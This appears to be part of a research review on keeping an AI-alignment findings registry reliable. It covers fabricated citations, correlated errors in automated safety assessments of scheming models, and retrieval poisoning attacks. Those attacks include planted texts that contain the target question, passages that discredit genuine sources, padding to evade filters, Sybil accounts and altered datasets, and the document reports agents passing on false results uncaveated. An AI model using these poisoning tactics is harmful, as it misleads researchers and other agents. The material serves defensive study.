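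Registry entries can also overstate failures. A registry should list the method that Wen and colleagues tried in production as "open" rather than "failed", because they tested only one way of drawing out the model's preferences and suspected that their own implementation was at fault. They also found that reinforcement learning approaches mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. An entry that recorded those failures without the model's size could wrongly discourage researchers from trying the approaches on larger models.

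### References to work that does not exist

A false reference makes an entry look better supported than it is. In late 2025, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published two reports with sources that AI appeared to have invented. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, found that many of the links did not work. According to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, the magazine Der Spiegel said that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report, about 5%, were incorrect.

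South Africa's draft national AI policy had a similar problem. The government published the draft on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it 16 days later, according to Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* reports that at least six of the draft's 67 academic citations were fabricated. The responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper checks, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026).

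The rate is lower in research papers, but the total is large. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references and measured how much the share with untraceable titles had risen since language models came into use. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. On the preprint server arXiv, about 0.39% of references were invented by August 2025. At that rate, the example registry would contain about 31 false references if each of its 1,600 entries cited five papers.

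Fake references are usually scattered among real ones, so checking two or three per entry would miss many of them. Reviewers miss them too. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% get past arXiv's moderators, and 85% of the fake references in a sample of biology preprints were still in the published journal versions.

The problem is also growing. In 2023, one biomedical paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference, and by early 2026 it was one in 277, according to a study summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). AI researchers make the same mistake. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one non-existent reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

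A dead link is a useful but weak warning sign, because websites move their pages. Working links can also mislead. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that 29 had working links or identifiers that led to unrelated papers. A curator's program should therefore compare the title and authors at the link with those in the entry. A well-known author is no reassurance, because Zhao and colleagues found that invented references tend to credit already prominent researchers.

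No program of this kind can detect when a contributor cites a real paper for something it does not show, so someone has to read the source. *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that wrote 166 papers automatically, lists such citations among common integrity failures.

### Why AI errors may be harder to notice and more alike

A curator can find all the errors described so far by checking an entry against its files or sources. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that the worst errors in automated alignment research will be ones that nobody knows how to check. In their view, this could lead a company to deploy a dangerous AI system even if the AI agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. Their argument has five main premises:

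1. Before deploying a new AI system, researchers need an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of the probability that the system is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly pursuing a hidden aim.
2. The assessment depends on judgements that people tend to get wrong. Researchers cannot safely give a dangerous system the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to decide what indirect tests show about its behaviour, and how much confidence many overlapping results should give them.
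3. Research that depends on such judgements will contain systematic errors that reviewers miss, whether people or AI systems do the work.
4. Errors by AI systems will be harder to find. Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers do not notice. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. Agents built on the same model may share the same blind spots. They can also produce more work than people can review, and may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow.
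5. In other fields, later experiments or failed products expose mistakes. In alignment, the first clear sign of a mistake could be a misaligned system that is already in use.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to make these judgements well the first time. Human feedback alone can't teach them this, because people would approve some wrong answers.

The risk from shared errors is easy to underestimate. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a system is not scheming. Each would give that result 90% of the time if the system was not scheming, and 30% of the time if it was. If the estimated chance of scheming started at 50%, ten independent studies would reduce it to about one in 59,000.

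Now suppose that all ten studies depend on the same assumption about how AI systems behave, and that there is a 10% chance that this assumption is wrong. If it is wrong, each study gives a reassuring result 90% of the time whether or not the system is scheming. The chance of scheming is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.9^{10}}{0.9 \times 0.3^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.9^{10}} \approx 9\%.$$

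A thousand more studies that relied on the same assumption would leave the chance at about 9%. As with copied failure entries, counting the studies as independent makes a reader far too confident, even if each study has no errors of its own.

Some readers of the paper made the fair point that people already know AI-written research is unreliable and will give it less weight. They expect the main harm to be wasted effort, since a million AI-written papers might change people's minds only as much as a few thousand human ones. But readers have to limit the weight of the whole group, because discounting each study separately does not solve the problem. In the example above, each study triples the odds that the system is safe. A cautious reader who halved that factor to 1.5 would still put the chance of scheming at 1.7% after ten studies and below 0.001% after 30.

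People also disagree about how much alignment research is so hard to judge. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that much experimental alignment work resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Another objection is that engineering teams can measure which situations their tests have covered and turn each failure they find into a routine check. That would make part of the second premise less worrying, though it would not show whether the tests measure the right thing or how to combine results that share an assumption. Others object that the argument applies to accumulating tests of the next AI system and is weaker against using AI to build a theory of alignment from scratch.

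The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed. Lee and colleagues' grader could find 114 faulty papers because it had the agents' files, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues gave human researchers the same tests, so their results cannot show that AI errors are harder to notice than human ones. The August 2026 study of alignment agents offers some indirect support for the claim that AI errors are more alike. Nearly all the methods for some problems in that study followed one line of earlier work, though similar choices do not always lead to similar mistakes.

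Agreement among entries is a warning sign when they also share a model, dataset, measuring tool or untested assumption. If 40 entries in the example registry used the same faulty test for deception, a curator who checked each one against its own logs would find nothing wrong. To find the error, the curator would have to group the entries by test and then check the test itself.

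## How motivated contributors can mislead systems that retrieve entries

A motivated contributor can pick a question, decide what readers should conclude and write an entry that supports that conclusion. Nobody appears to have documented a case of this in alignment research, but it happens elsewhere, and since 2024 security researchers have measured how often it works against systems that answer from retrieved text.

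### Who might gain

The best-documented motive is commercial. Marketers now write web content so that AI systems will find and recommend it, a practice called generative engine optimisation. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) collects marketers' claims that the practice raises their customers' profits, though these come from anecdotes and case studies. After a draft of the study became public, moderators of online medical-supplement forums said that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through forum pages, and changed how they moderate.

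Hoaxers may have no material motive. One editor of the Chinese Wikipedia, whom Vice described as a bored housewife, wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went unnoticed for more than a decade. An entry on a narrow technical point could have just as few readers able to spot a fake. The same study cites a 2025 Wired report that chatbots were repeating sanctioned Russian propaganda, but this doesn't show that a state was targeting chatbots, since they can also repeat propaganda written only for people.

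Applying these motives to an alignment registry is conjecture. A developer could mark its own method as "worked" or a rival's as "failed". A group that wants money and researchers for its agenda could keep its failed approaches listed as "open". A state could try to waste a competitor's research time. Concern for their reputations would deter many of these contributors if entries carried real names. Those who went ahead might prefer false dead ends, which tend to last longer than false successes.

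### What a planted text has to do

Most later work builds on definitions from Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, who tested models that are now long out of date. Let $D$ be the document store, $\Gamma$ the set of planted texts, and $E(Q; D \cup \Gamma)$ the $k$ texts that the search program ranks closest to question $Q$. For each of $M$ questions, the attacker has chosen a wrong answer $R_i$. The *attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the system gives that answer:

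$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{LLM}\big(Q_i, E(Q_i; D \cup \Gamma)\big) = R_i\right].$$

Zou and colleagues derived two conditions for a planted text $P$ to succeed. The *retrieval condition* is that the search program fetches it for the target question:

$$P \in E(Q; D \cup \Gamma).$$

The *generation condition* is that the model gives the wanted answer when $P$ is the only text it reads:

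$$\text{LLM}(Q, \{P\}) = R.$$

In one experiment, researchers planted five texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 clean passages from Wikipedia. The system read five passages per question and gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The attacker did not need access to the store, the model or the search program. Including the question in each planted text was enough to bring that text to the top of the search results. Planted texts took nearly all five places, so the model rarely received a correct passage.

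Texts that met only one condition did worse. Copies of the question always reached the model but produced the attacker's intended answer only 3% of the time. False passages without the question succeeded 69% of the time, because only about half of them reached the model. On a second set of questions, nearly all the false passages without the question reached the model, and the attack succeeded every time. So an attacker doesn't always need to add the question to get a false passage retrieved.

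### From five texts to one

Planting five texts for every question is conspicuous, and it leaves the model little correct evidence. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) limited the attacker to one per question. The earlier attack then succeeded only 52% to 69% of the time on the Wikipedia questions, depending on the model. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded 84% to 98% of the time across three sets of questions and four OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-4o mini. Its planted text contradicts the sources that give the right answer and also attacks their credibility.

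A single text can determine a system's answer partly because the system often retrieves few other relevant passages. For most of the 50 ordinary questions that researchers checked, fewer than three of the five retrieved passages were relevant. But having the system read 30 passages instead of five made little difference.

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) presented the false answer as a recent change in accepted knowledge. One planted text per question succeeded 61% to 91% of the time. These figures are less certain because each comes from a single run on 100 questions, and the AI model that wrote the planted texts also judged whether they had worked. The attacked models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, but the document stores were much closer in size to a registry than Wikipedia is, with about 120, 200 and 9,139 clean passages. A single PoisonedRAG-style text succeeded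 only 22% to 46% of the time in these stores, so the wording of a planted text mattered a good deal.

Requiring a system to justify its answers does not necessarily make it safer. *ADMIT* (2025) describes an attack on AI fact-checkers, which must give reasons and can have access to reliable sources. The attack succeeded 86% of the time on average, with fewer than one planted passage per million.

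### Edits to pages that agents keep reading

In all these attacks, the attacker wrote a text for a known question. A 2026 study by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov at Cornell Tech tested whether an attacker could succeed without knowing the question. Deep-research agents turn a user's question into several web searches. Nobody can predict the exact searches, but the agents often retrieve the same pages. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription, 17% to 23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved came from sites with user-written content. One video turned up for 11 questions.

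For each topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that came up most often and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business. They altered only the search results that reached the agent, so the real page stayed as it was. The chance that the final report mentioned the invention is

$$P(\text{mention}) = P(\text{exposure}) \times P(\text{mention} \mid \text{exposure}),$$

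where exposure means that the altered text reached the agent. The two factors correspond roughly to the retrieval and generation conditions.

| Agent | Exposure | Mention after exposure | Mention overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

When the agents read whole discussion threads, the planted text made up less than 4% of what they retrieved, but 30% to 53% of the exposed reports mentioned the invention. After exposure, the agents mentioned an invented roadside-assistance company at least 45% of the time but an invented cryptocurrency at most 30% of the time. In a separate test on 460 questions about supplements, 10% of reports recommended a compound that does not exist.

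These rates probably overstate how often a similar edit would turn a "failed" into a "worked", because getting a product mentioned is easier than reversing a conclusion. They are closer to the chance that an agent would add a worthless method to its list of candidates. Exposure also varies widely between systems. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research, though the Cornell Tech researchers could not test the attack on either.

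### How far this carries over to a registry

An attacker would find it easier to get a misleading entry retrieved in a registry than on the open web, because research questions are predictable and even an honest entry's claim field resembles the question it answers. To reach readers interested in deception probes, for example, an attacker only has to file an entry about deception probes.

Short entries also help the attacker. *Confundo* (2026) found that earlier attacks worked only when the system did not have to process the documents first, for instance because they were too short to need splitting into passages. This is a fair criticism of the laboratory figures for long documents, and *Confundo* presents an attack that survives the processing. But a registry entry may fit in a single passage, so the earlier attacks would rarely face this obstacle.

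The generation condition is harder to judge. A curator and fixed fields leave less room for persuasive writing, so an ordinary false passage models a false entry better than a specially written one. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, compared the two kinds of passage on 921 questions. All the systems ran on GPT-5-mini, and each received one planted passage. The table counts only questions that a system answered correctly without the planted passage.

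| System | CorruptRAG passage | Ordinary false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Reads ten passages once | 81.9% | 30.7% |
| Agent that can search again | 43.8% | 9.4% |
| One agent per passage, then a debate | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Reads everything on the topic | 24.4% | 16.1% |

The rates for ordinary passages are low partly because only about 61% of those passages reached the model in the first three systems. Korn found that passages that did reach the model misled the basic system 49.3% of the time and the agent that could search again 14.9% of the time. These figures are probably better estimates for a registry, because a false entry would usually reach the model.

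Even so, they may be too optimistic. Korn kept only questions for which the search had found a correct passage, and many were general-knowledge questions that a model might answer from memory. On a narrow point, a registry may contain only one entry, and the model may have no other knowledge to check it against. The system that read everything on the topic had about 2,600 passages to compare with the planted one, and Korn could not tell how much of its resistance came from careful comparison and how much from the planted passage simply being outnumbered. The example registry has only 1,600 entries in total, and perhaps three of them concern linear probes on long agent tasks.

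*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested search agents on 15,476 generated articles about imaginary companies, court cases and events, and excluded questions that GPT-5 could answer without the articles, so that agents could not rely on memory. Placing one false article at the top of the first search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though several accurate articles supported the right answer and the agents could search as often as they liked. Agents rarely searched further when sources disagreed, and they stayed confident when they were wrong.

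This experiment is the closest match to a research agent asking a registry about something new. It is harsher than real use because the researchers guaranteed the false article first place, but milder because a registry may have no honest entry to find. The models in all these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better. Korn notes that in another benchmark, systems built on Claude resisted much better than the rest. Until someone runs such tests on a real registry with current models, an operator should assume that one well-placed false entry will often mislead an agent that searches once, and will sometimes mislead an agent that checks.

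### Misleading readers with true entries

A contributor can also mislead without writing anything false. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) started from 1,090 rumours about six news events. For each rumour, one AI agent gathered true statements, a second arranged them into a series of posts, and a third checked the posts against the sources and asked for revisions. The posts never presented the rumour as an established fact. *Sybil accounts* (accounts that one party runs to look like many independent contributors) then published the posts.

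In one case, posts separately reported hostages in a café and a count of 13 people, and the model reading them concluded that there were 13 hostages. Across 14 models, the average rate of accepting the rumour was 74.4% for proprietary models and 70.3% for open ones. In 56 of 84 combinations of model and event, the model accepted the rumour with a reported confidence of 0.8 or more in at least half of the runs. On one event, the full procedure for carefully arranging the posts succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a single agent with one prompt.

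Three true entries could do the same in a registry:

- A linear probe catches 94% of short factual lies.
- Deceptive agents often tell short factual lies during long tasks.
- A company has run a linear probe on its agents for six months and has seen no sign of deception.

A reader might well conclude that linear probes catch deception in long tasks, although entry 0412 contradicts this. A curator who checked each entry against its evidence would find nothing wrong.

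These results also cast doubt on whether the generation condition is necessary, as Zou and colleagues claim, because none of the posts in this study would have established the rumour by itself. Dahal and Xiong (2026) built a test of the same weakness in *Prevented is Not Protected*, where a planted passage supplies one half of a wrong answer and a genuine passage supplies the other. Screening entries one at a time can miss both kinds of manipulation.

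Asking several models doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same inference. Hu and colleagues had five copies of a model read the posts. Acceptance stayed above 50% under a majority vote, and also when another model judged the five reports alongside the original posts. But the accuracy of four models improved by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points when a program checked whether any single post directly supported the claim and gave the model the result. A registry could apply the same rule by requiring an agent to name one entry that directly supports each conclusion.

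### Filters that remove suspicious text

The simplest defence is to delete suspicious passages before the model reads them. Published filters often look excellent, but *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reviewed 21 evaluations of defences and found that many of the tests were too easy. In eight, the planted passages contained the target question word for word, and in five others they stood out by their length or repetition. Twelve evaluations did not report how many honest passages the filter would remove at the setting its designers used.

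Small changes to the planted text defeated some of these filters. RAGuard, which compares the two halves of a passage and checks the passage's similarity to the question, missed 19.1% of PoisonedRAG's texts. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from each text, 93% of the texts could still reach the model, and RAGuard missed 76.3%. The first stage of another filter, TrustRAG, groups similar passages and removes suspicious groups. It caught all the planted medical texts until the researchers padded them with meaningless filler to the length of an ordinary passage, after which it missed 82.7%. The researchers also built their own filter, which let through 97.7% of the planted texts when they attacked it with full knowledge of its rules.

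These cues would be even weaker in a registry, because honest entries about a question also repeat its words, and fixed fields tend to make all entries similar in length and style. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) treats a collection's subject as a main influence on how hard planted text is to detect, and notes that RAGuard has had limited success on technical material. It also summarises a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences, in which combining defences worked better than using any single one but still left some risk.

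Other filters did no better against single texts:

- **Asking a language model to spot planted text.** This caught 95% of prompt injections in tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues but only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts, and it wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones. Unlike prompt injections, CorruptRAG's texts contain no instructions.
- **Looking for unnatural language.** The Cornell Tech researchers found that their planted snippets were slightly more fluent than real users' comments, so a filter for garbled text would have removed the wrong ones.
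- **Comparing the finished report with a normal one.** A manipulated report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled one another.
- **Removing near-duplicates.** This can thin out a crude attack with several copies. But a language model can write a different version of the same false passage each time, and an attack with only one text has no duplicates. In a registry, the filter might also remove honest replications, which often read much like the original entry.

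Filters can also remove honest contributors' entries. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, TrustRAG's first stage wrongly removed 24.4% of clean passages. If that rate held in a registry, a reader whose search retrieved four honest entries would lose about one of them on average.

Refusing all user-written sources is more reliable, because it removes the planted text along with everything else on those pages. When the Cornell Tech researchers did this with Co-STORM, the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and an automatic quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The score doesn't change much with the choice of sources, so the true loss may be larger. A registry that accepted entries only from a few known laboratories would likewise be harder to manipulate, but it would lose the small failed experiments that outsiders might have reported.

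### Reading each passage separately

Another approach lets the planted text through but limits its influence. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) has the model answer separately from each small group of passages, so one planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. A program counts the keywords in these answers, and the model writes its final answer from the keywords that appear often enough.

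With $k$ passages in groups of $\omega$, there are $m = \lceil k/\omega \rceil$ groups. If $m'$ of them contain a planted passage, the method can offer no guarantee once

$$m' > m - m'.$$

If the model reads five passages one at a time, the guarantee could hold with two planted passages but not three. If it reads them in pairs, there are only three groups, so two planted passages in different groups are enough to break the guarantee. Larger groups give the model more context for each answer but make the vote easier to manipulate.

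Dahal and Xiong tested a version of this method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with one or five planted passages. They used another language model to judge whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. On the Wikipedia questions with one planted passage, 42% of the basic system's answers endorsed the claim, compared with 20% of the keyword method's. On questions that require facts from more than one article, the keyword method showed no clear benefit, probably because reading passages separately also separates the facts. With five planted passages, more than half of the keyword method's answers endorsed the claim on both sets of questions.

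TrustRAG, which combines its filter with a step for resolving conflicts, did much better in these tests, with endorsement rates of 3% to 11%. With five planted passages, every retrieved passage could have been false, so the low rates may depend on what the model already knew. That knowledge would help less with a new alignment result. The tests also used the original PoisonedRAG texts, not the altered ones that got past TrustRAG's first stage in Kumar and Sahaym's tests.

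With one planted passage, telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsement from 42% to 55% on the Wikipedia questions and from 35% to 61% on the other set. Operators should not assume that a warning in the prompt is harmless. A detector based on retrieval scores stopped 59 of 60 apparent successes when there was one planted passage but none when there were five, perhaps because the planted passages no longer stood out from their neighbours.

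### Showing disagreement

Common ways of scoring a defence can penalise a system for being open about conflicting evidence. Many studies count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output. By this measure, TrustRAG seemed to prevent 20 wrong answers and introduce 20 new ones on one set of 100 questions. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 and found that it had actually prevented 16 and introduced six. In the other 14 apparent new errors, the system had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

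Unless prompted, models seldom give the right answer and also point out that the retrieved passages contradict each other. In Korn's tests with CorruptRAG, the basic system did both at most 7.5% of the time, and the debating agents at most 21.6%. The true rates are probably about half as high, because the model that graded the answers overcounted. The debating agents noticed more conflicts but often could not resolve them. Even with no planted passage, they gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions.

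A registry has an advantage over a collection of web pages because its entries have a status field. A program can find every entry about the same approach and display "two failed, one worked" above the results, without relying on the model to detect the disagreement. Korn cites research in which telling a model what kind of conflict its sources contained raised accuracy by about 24 points. However, those conflicts arose naturally, and an attacker could exploit the display by filing a false entry to make a settled result look disputed. Adding more honest evidence is only a partial defense. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues supplied extra correct texts, the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack fell from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG still succeeded about 80% of the time.

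### Counting sources instead of entries

Showing conflicting statuses encourages readers to count them, so the registry needs a rule for what counts as one vote. Suppose a research agent asks whether linear probes detect deception in long tasks and retrieves five entries. Two are failures reported by separate, honest groups, and the other three are false reports of success from one company.

| Rule | Worked | Failed | Result |
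|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per entry | 3 | 2 | Worked |
| One vote per source | 1 | 2 | Failed |
| One vote per source, with the three entries under three Sybil accounts | 3 | 2 | Worked |

Counting each source once stops a company from gaining influence by filing many entries under its own name, but the company can still open more accounts. An attacker needs only one more account than there are honest sources on a question to outnumber them. A narrow question may have only one or two honest sources, so two or three accounts would be enough.

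Giving new accounts less weight means an attacker needs more of them. If each established group has a weight of 1 and each new account a weight of 0.2, the three Sybil accounts have a combined weight of 0.6, against 2 for the two established groups. The attacker would need 11 new accounts to outweigh them. But the program has to apply the weights before it chooses which five entries to show. Otherwise, the 11 false entries could take all five places, and the agent would never see the two honest failures. Fetching at most one entry per source doesn't prevent this if each false entry has its own account. Patient attackers could also earn full weight by first filing accurate entries on easy questions, and honest newcomers would have little influence until they had done the same.

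*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses a more elaborate form of source weighting. It builds a graph linking documents that contradict each other, then keeps the largest set with no contradictions, preferring more reliable sources when sets are equally large. In the example, each false success contradicts both honest failures, so the largest consistent set is the three false entries. Reliability only breaks ties, so it doesn't affect this result. The method would give the right answer if the registry first merged entries from the same source, but an attacker with three Sybil accounts would get around this. The check can also remove honest documents. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, a version of it removed 42% of clean passages.

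The text of the three false entries need not reveal that one company wrote them. Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge this limit in their system, which keeps a trust score for each source but relies on whoever issues the accounts to prevent one person from holding many. A registry that counts sources therefore needs identity checks before an account can write, and evidence, such as raw transcripts, that would show whether three reported experiments were separate.

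## Whether research agents notice planted data

Raw data and transcripts help a curator only if they are genuine. An attacker who plants altered data does not need to write false entries, because honest people's research agents can find the data, analyse them correctly and report a false result in good faith. If this happens separately at three laboratories, the registry gains three entries from real groups. All three groups would pass identity checks, and the false result would get three votes under a rule of one vote per source.

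Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, call this "indirect data poisoning" and compare it with the tobacco industry's campaign against the evidence that smoking causes cancer. A late-1960s memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson contains the line "Doubt is our product". The company planned to create controversy by working favourable views into research publications. Pesticide and drug companies have since used similar methods. They funded the research, had professional writers draft the papers, recruited academics as the named authors and hid their own role. Someone who plants a dataset can do without the money and willing academics these methods required, and can later cite the misled studies as independent findings.

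### How the experiment worked

In July 2026, Gyevnár and colleagues published a test of this attack on three research agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro). For each of five topics, they downloaded a real dataset and altered a copy.

| Topic | What the genuine data support | Main alterations |
|---|---|---|
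| Hiring discrimination | The gap in callbacks between majority and minority applicants has changed little | Added invented studies after 2021, where the original ends |
| Immigration and fertility in Europe | The two are not strongly correlated | Changed values to create a strong correlation |
| Generative AI and motivation | Motivation drops when people lose the AI tool | Raised or lowered the motivation scores |
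| Traffic stops in Philadelphia | The rate of stops involving Black drivers has stayed about the same | Added invented records from mid-2018 to the end of 2024 |
| Self-driving car safety | Self-driving cars have fewer accidents, by raw count | Invented mileage and accidents, and changed severity labels |

They made two versions of each copy, one to reverse the genuine finding and one to exaggerate it, and put only one online at a time. Every copy came with misleading documentation, such as a README file written to support the false conclusion. None of the documentation contained instructions to the agent.

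One author altered the data while another wrote the research prompts, which never mentioned a dataset. The minimal prompt was a single neutral sentence. The targeted prompt added some direction on method, and the critical prompt asked the agent to contrast theories and watch for sources of bias. Each combination was repeated five times, for a total of 3 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 450 runs.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the reports and logs. One author also scored 45 runs by hand, and those scores closely matched the model's (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

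### What the agents did with the data

The agents retrieved the planted data in 84.22% of runs. In 49.56%, the final report included a false result without any caveat. This includes runs where the agent reported false statistics but drew no false conclusion from them. In another 9.78%, the report included the false result with a caveat or some sign of suspicion.

| Agent | False result without caveat | Flagged a problem |
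|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex | 31.3% | 11.3% |
| All three | 49.6% | 6.0% |

Even the 6.0% figure overstates how often agents suspected manipulation. It represents 27 of the 450 runs, and in 23 of those the agent attributed the problem to a mistake in method or reporting. The agent suspected deliberate manipulation in only four runs.

A registry entry usually links directly to its data, so the rates among runs that retrieved the planted data are probably a better guide for a curator. In those runs, agents reported the false result without a caveat 59% of the time and flagged a problem 7% of the time.

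Whether the attack tried to reverse a finding or exaggerate it made no measurable difference to its success rate, which was 60.4% for reversals and 58.2% for exaggerations, counting runs with and without caveats. The rate of success without a caveat varied more by topic, from 35.6% for self-driving cars to 68.9% for AI and motivation. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that agents had weak expectations about motivation because the question is new and the findings are disputed. Many alignment questions are also new and have disputed findings.

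Critical prompts lowered the share of runs with a false conclusion from 61.3% to 26.7%, but did not make agents reliably better at detecting the manipulation. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to agents not retrieving the planted data, but their figures suggest this played a smaller role. Retrieval fell from 90.7% to 76.7%, which would account for less than 10 points of the 35-point drop. Among runs that retrieved the data, the share with a false conclusion fell from 68% to 35%. Some agents set the data aside because it had not been peer reviewed, but agents more often judged it too weak or unsuitable for the question. An attacker could avoid the more common objection by planting a larger and better-designed dataset.

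### Doubting the genuine dataset

Some agents retrieved both the genuine dataset and the altered copy, then questioned the genuine one. The planted documentation encouraged this. The README for the motivation topic criticised the original study's methods and described invented improvements to its data collection. CorruptRAG's planted texts used the same tactic.

Agents also attributed credentials to the planted data that nobody had claimed. One agent described an altered dataset as pre-registered. Another said that a peer-reviewed paper citing the original also cited the copy. When the planted data produced a surprising result, agents often explained it by combining real literature with the false documentation, which would make the error hard to trace.

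Gyevnár and colleagues give examples of this behaviour but don't count how often it occurred. Even so, registry operators can't assume that an agent with access to both versions will choose the right one. An agent that rejects the genuine data might also file an entry calling the original experiment unsound, and the registry would then wrongly record a dead end as well as a false success.

### A scientist persona and a provenance audit

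In a second series of 450 runs, the researchers tested two defences that anyone can add to an agent's instructions. The first was a "scientist" persona, a description of an honest, critical and statistically rigorous researcher. The second added a provenance audit to that persona, in which the agent ran five checks on each dataset and gave it an overall risk score. Each defence had 150 runs, and another 150 new runs used only the minimal prompt.

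| Outcome | Minimal prompt | Scientist persona | Provenance audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the planted data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| False result, with or without a caveat | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Flagged a problem | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

With the persona, 16.67% of runs still produced a false result with no caveat, compared with none with the audit. The persona made agents more hesitant about their conclusions but barely changed which data they analysed. Agents with the audit often rejected the planted data before using them, and they identified deliberate manipulation in 58.7% of runs, compared with 14.0% for the persona alone.

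Agents with the audit still used the planted data in 60 of the 150 runs. In 47 of these, the agent either identified the manipulation or kept the false results out of its report. In the other 13, the agent reported a false result with a caveat or a partial warning. A reader of the full report would see that warning, but a registry that copied only the result into its status field would lose it.

Even with zero failures in 150 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.5% if the runs were independent. The runs also shared ten altered datasets, all made by the same person, so they are weak evidence of how well the audit would handle a different style of manipulation.

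Detection under the audit rose further, from 77.3% to 96.0%, when the researchers counted a dataset as suspicious if any of the three agents flagged it. The agents were built on models from three companies and seldom missed the same cases. Five copies of one model helped less in Hu and colleagues' study.

### What the five checks contribute

Gyevnár and colleagues used a regression to see which checks were associated with a high-risk verdict. The odds ratio below measures how much a worse score on a check raised the odds of that verdict.

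| Check | The agent's task | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Related datasets | Compare scale, distribution and layout with other data on the topic | 648 |
| Statistical anomalies | Look for odd ranges, averages or distributions | 145 |
| Referencing papers | Find a credible publication that uses the dataset | 33 |
| Social markers | Examine stars, downloads and citations | 30 |
| Caution about poisoning | Consider whether someone altered the data to bias the results | – |

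They give no ratio for the caution, but the logs suggested that it prompted agents to consider manipulation at all.

The regression predicts each agent's verdict from that agent's own scores, so the ratios show which checks the agents relied on. These may not be the checks that best expose planted data. Identifying those would require removing the checks one at a time. Ratios in the hundreds usually mean that a bad score almost settled the verdict, so their exact size means little.

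Agents found anomalies such as uniform distributions and impossible values. These are signs of careless fabrication, and an attacker can avoid them by drawing the invented values from a model fitted to the real data.

### How well the results would hold elsewhere

To keep false data off the public internet, the researchers stored it in private repositories and wrote a search tool that made them look public. They told the agents to try this tool first. The tool also returned many genuine datasets. In spot checks without the instruction, agents still searched for data, but they might retrieve the false data at a different rate on the open web.

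*Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* (Tangermann) describes a real-world case involving papers instead of datasets. In 2024, a team led from the University of Gothenburg uploaded two fake studies of an invented skin condition. Within weeks, leading chatbots were describing the condition as real. Peer-reviewed papers later cited the fake studies, which contained odd references to *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons*.

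Containment may also have made the audit look too effective. New private repositories would normally have few downloads or stars, which makes them easy to distrust. A real attacker could add stars from fake accounts, and three of the four platforms in the experiment count downloads by a repository's owner. Qubit's *Magyar kutató figyelmeztet*, a Hungarian news article based on an interview with Gyevnár, calls the reliance on such signals a major limitation. Gyevnár also doubted that anyone could always identify misled studies afterwards, because many papers do not describe the data they used, or how they used it, in enough detail.

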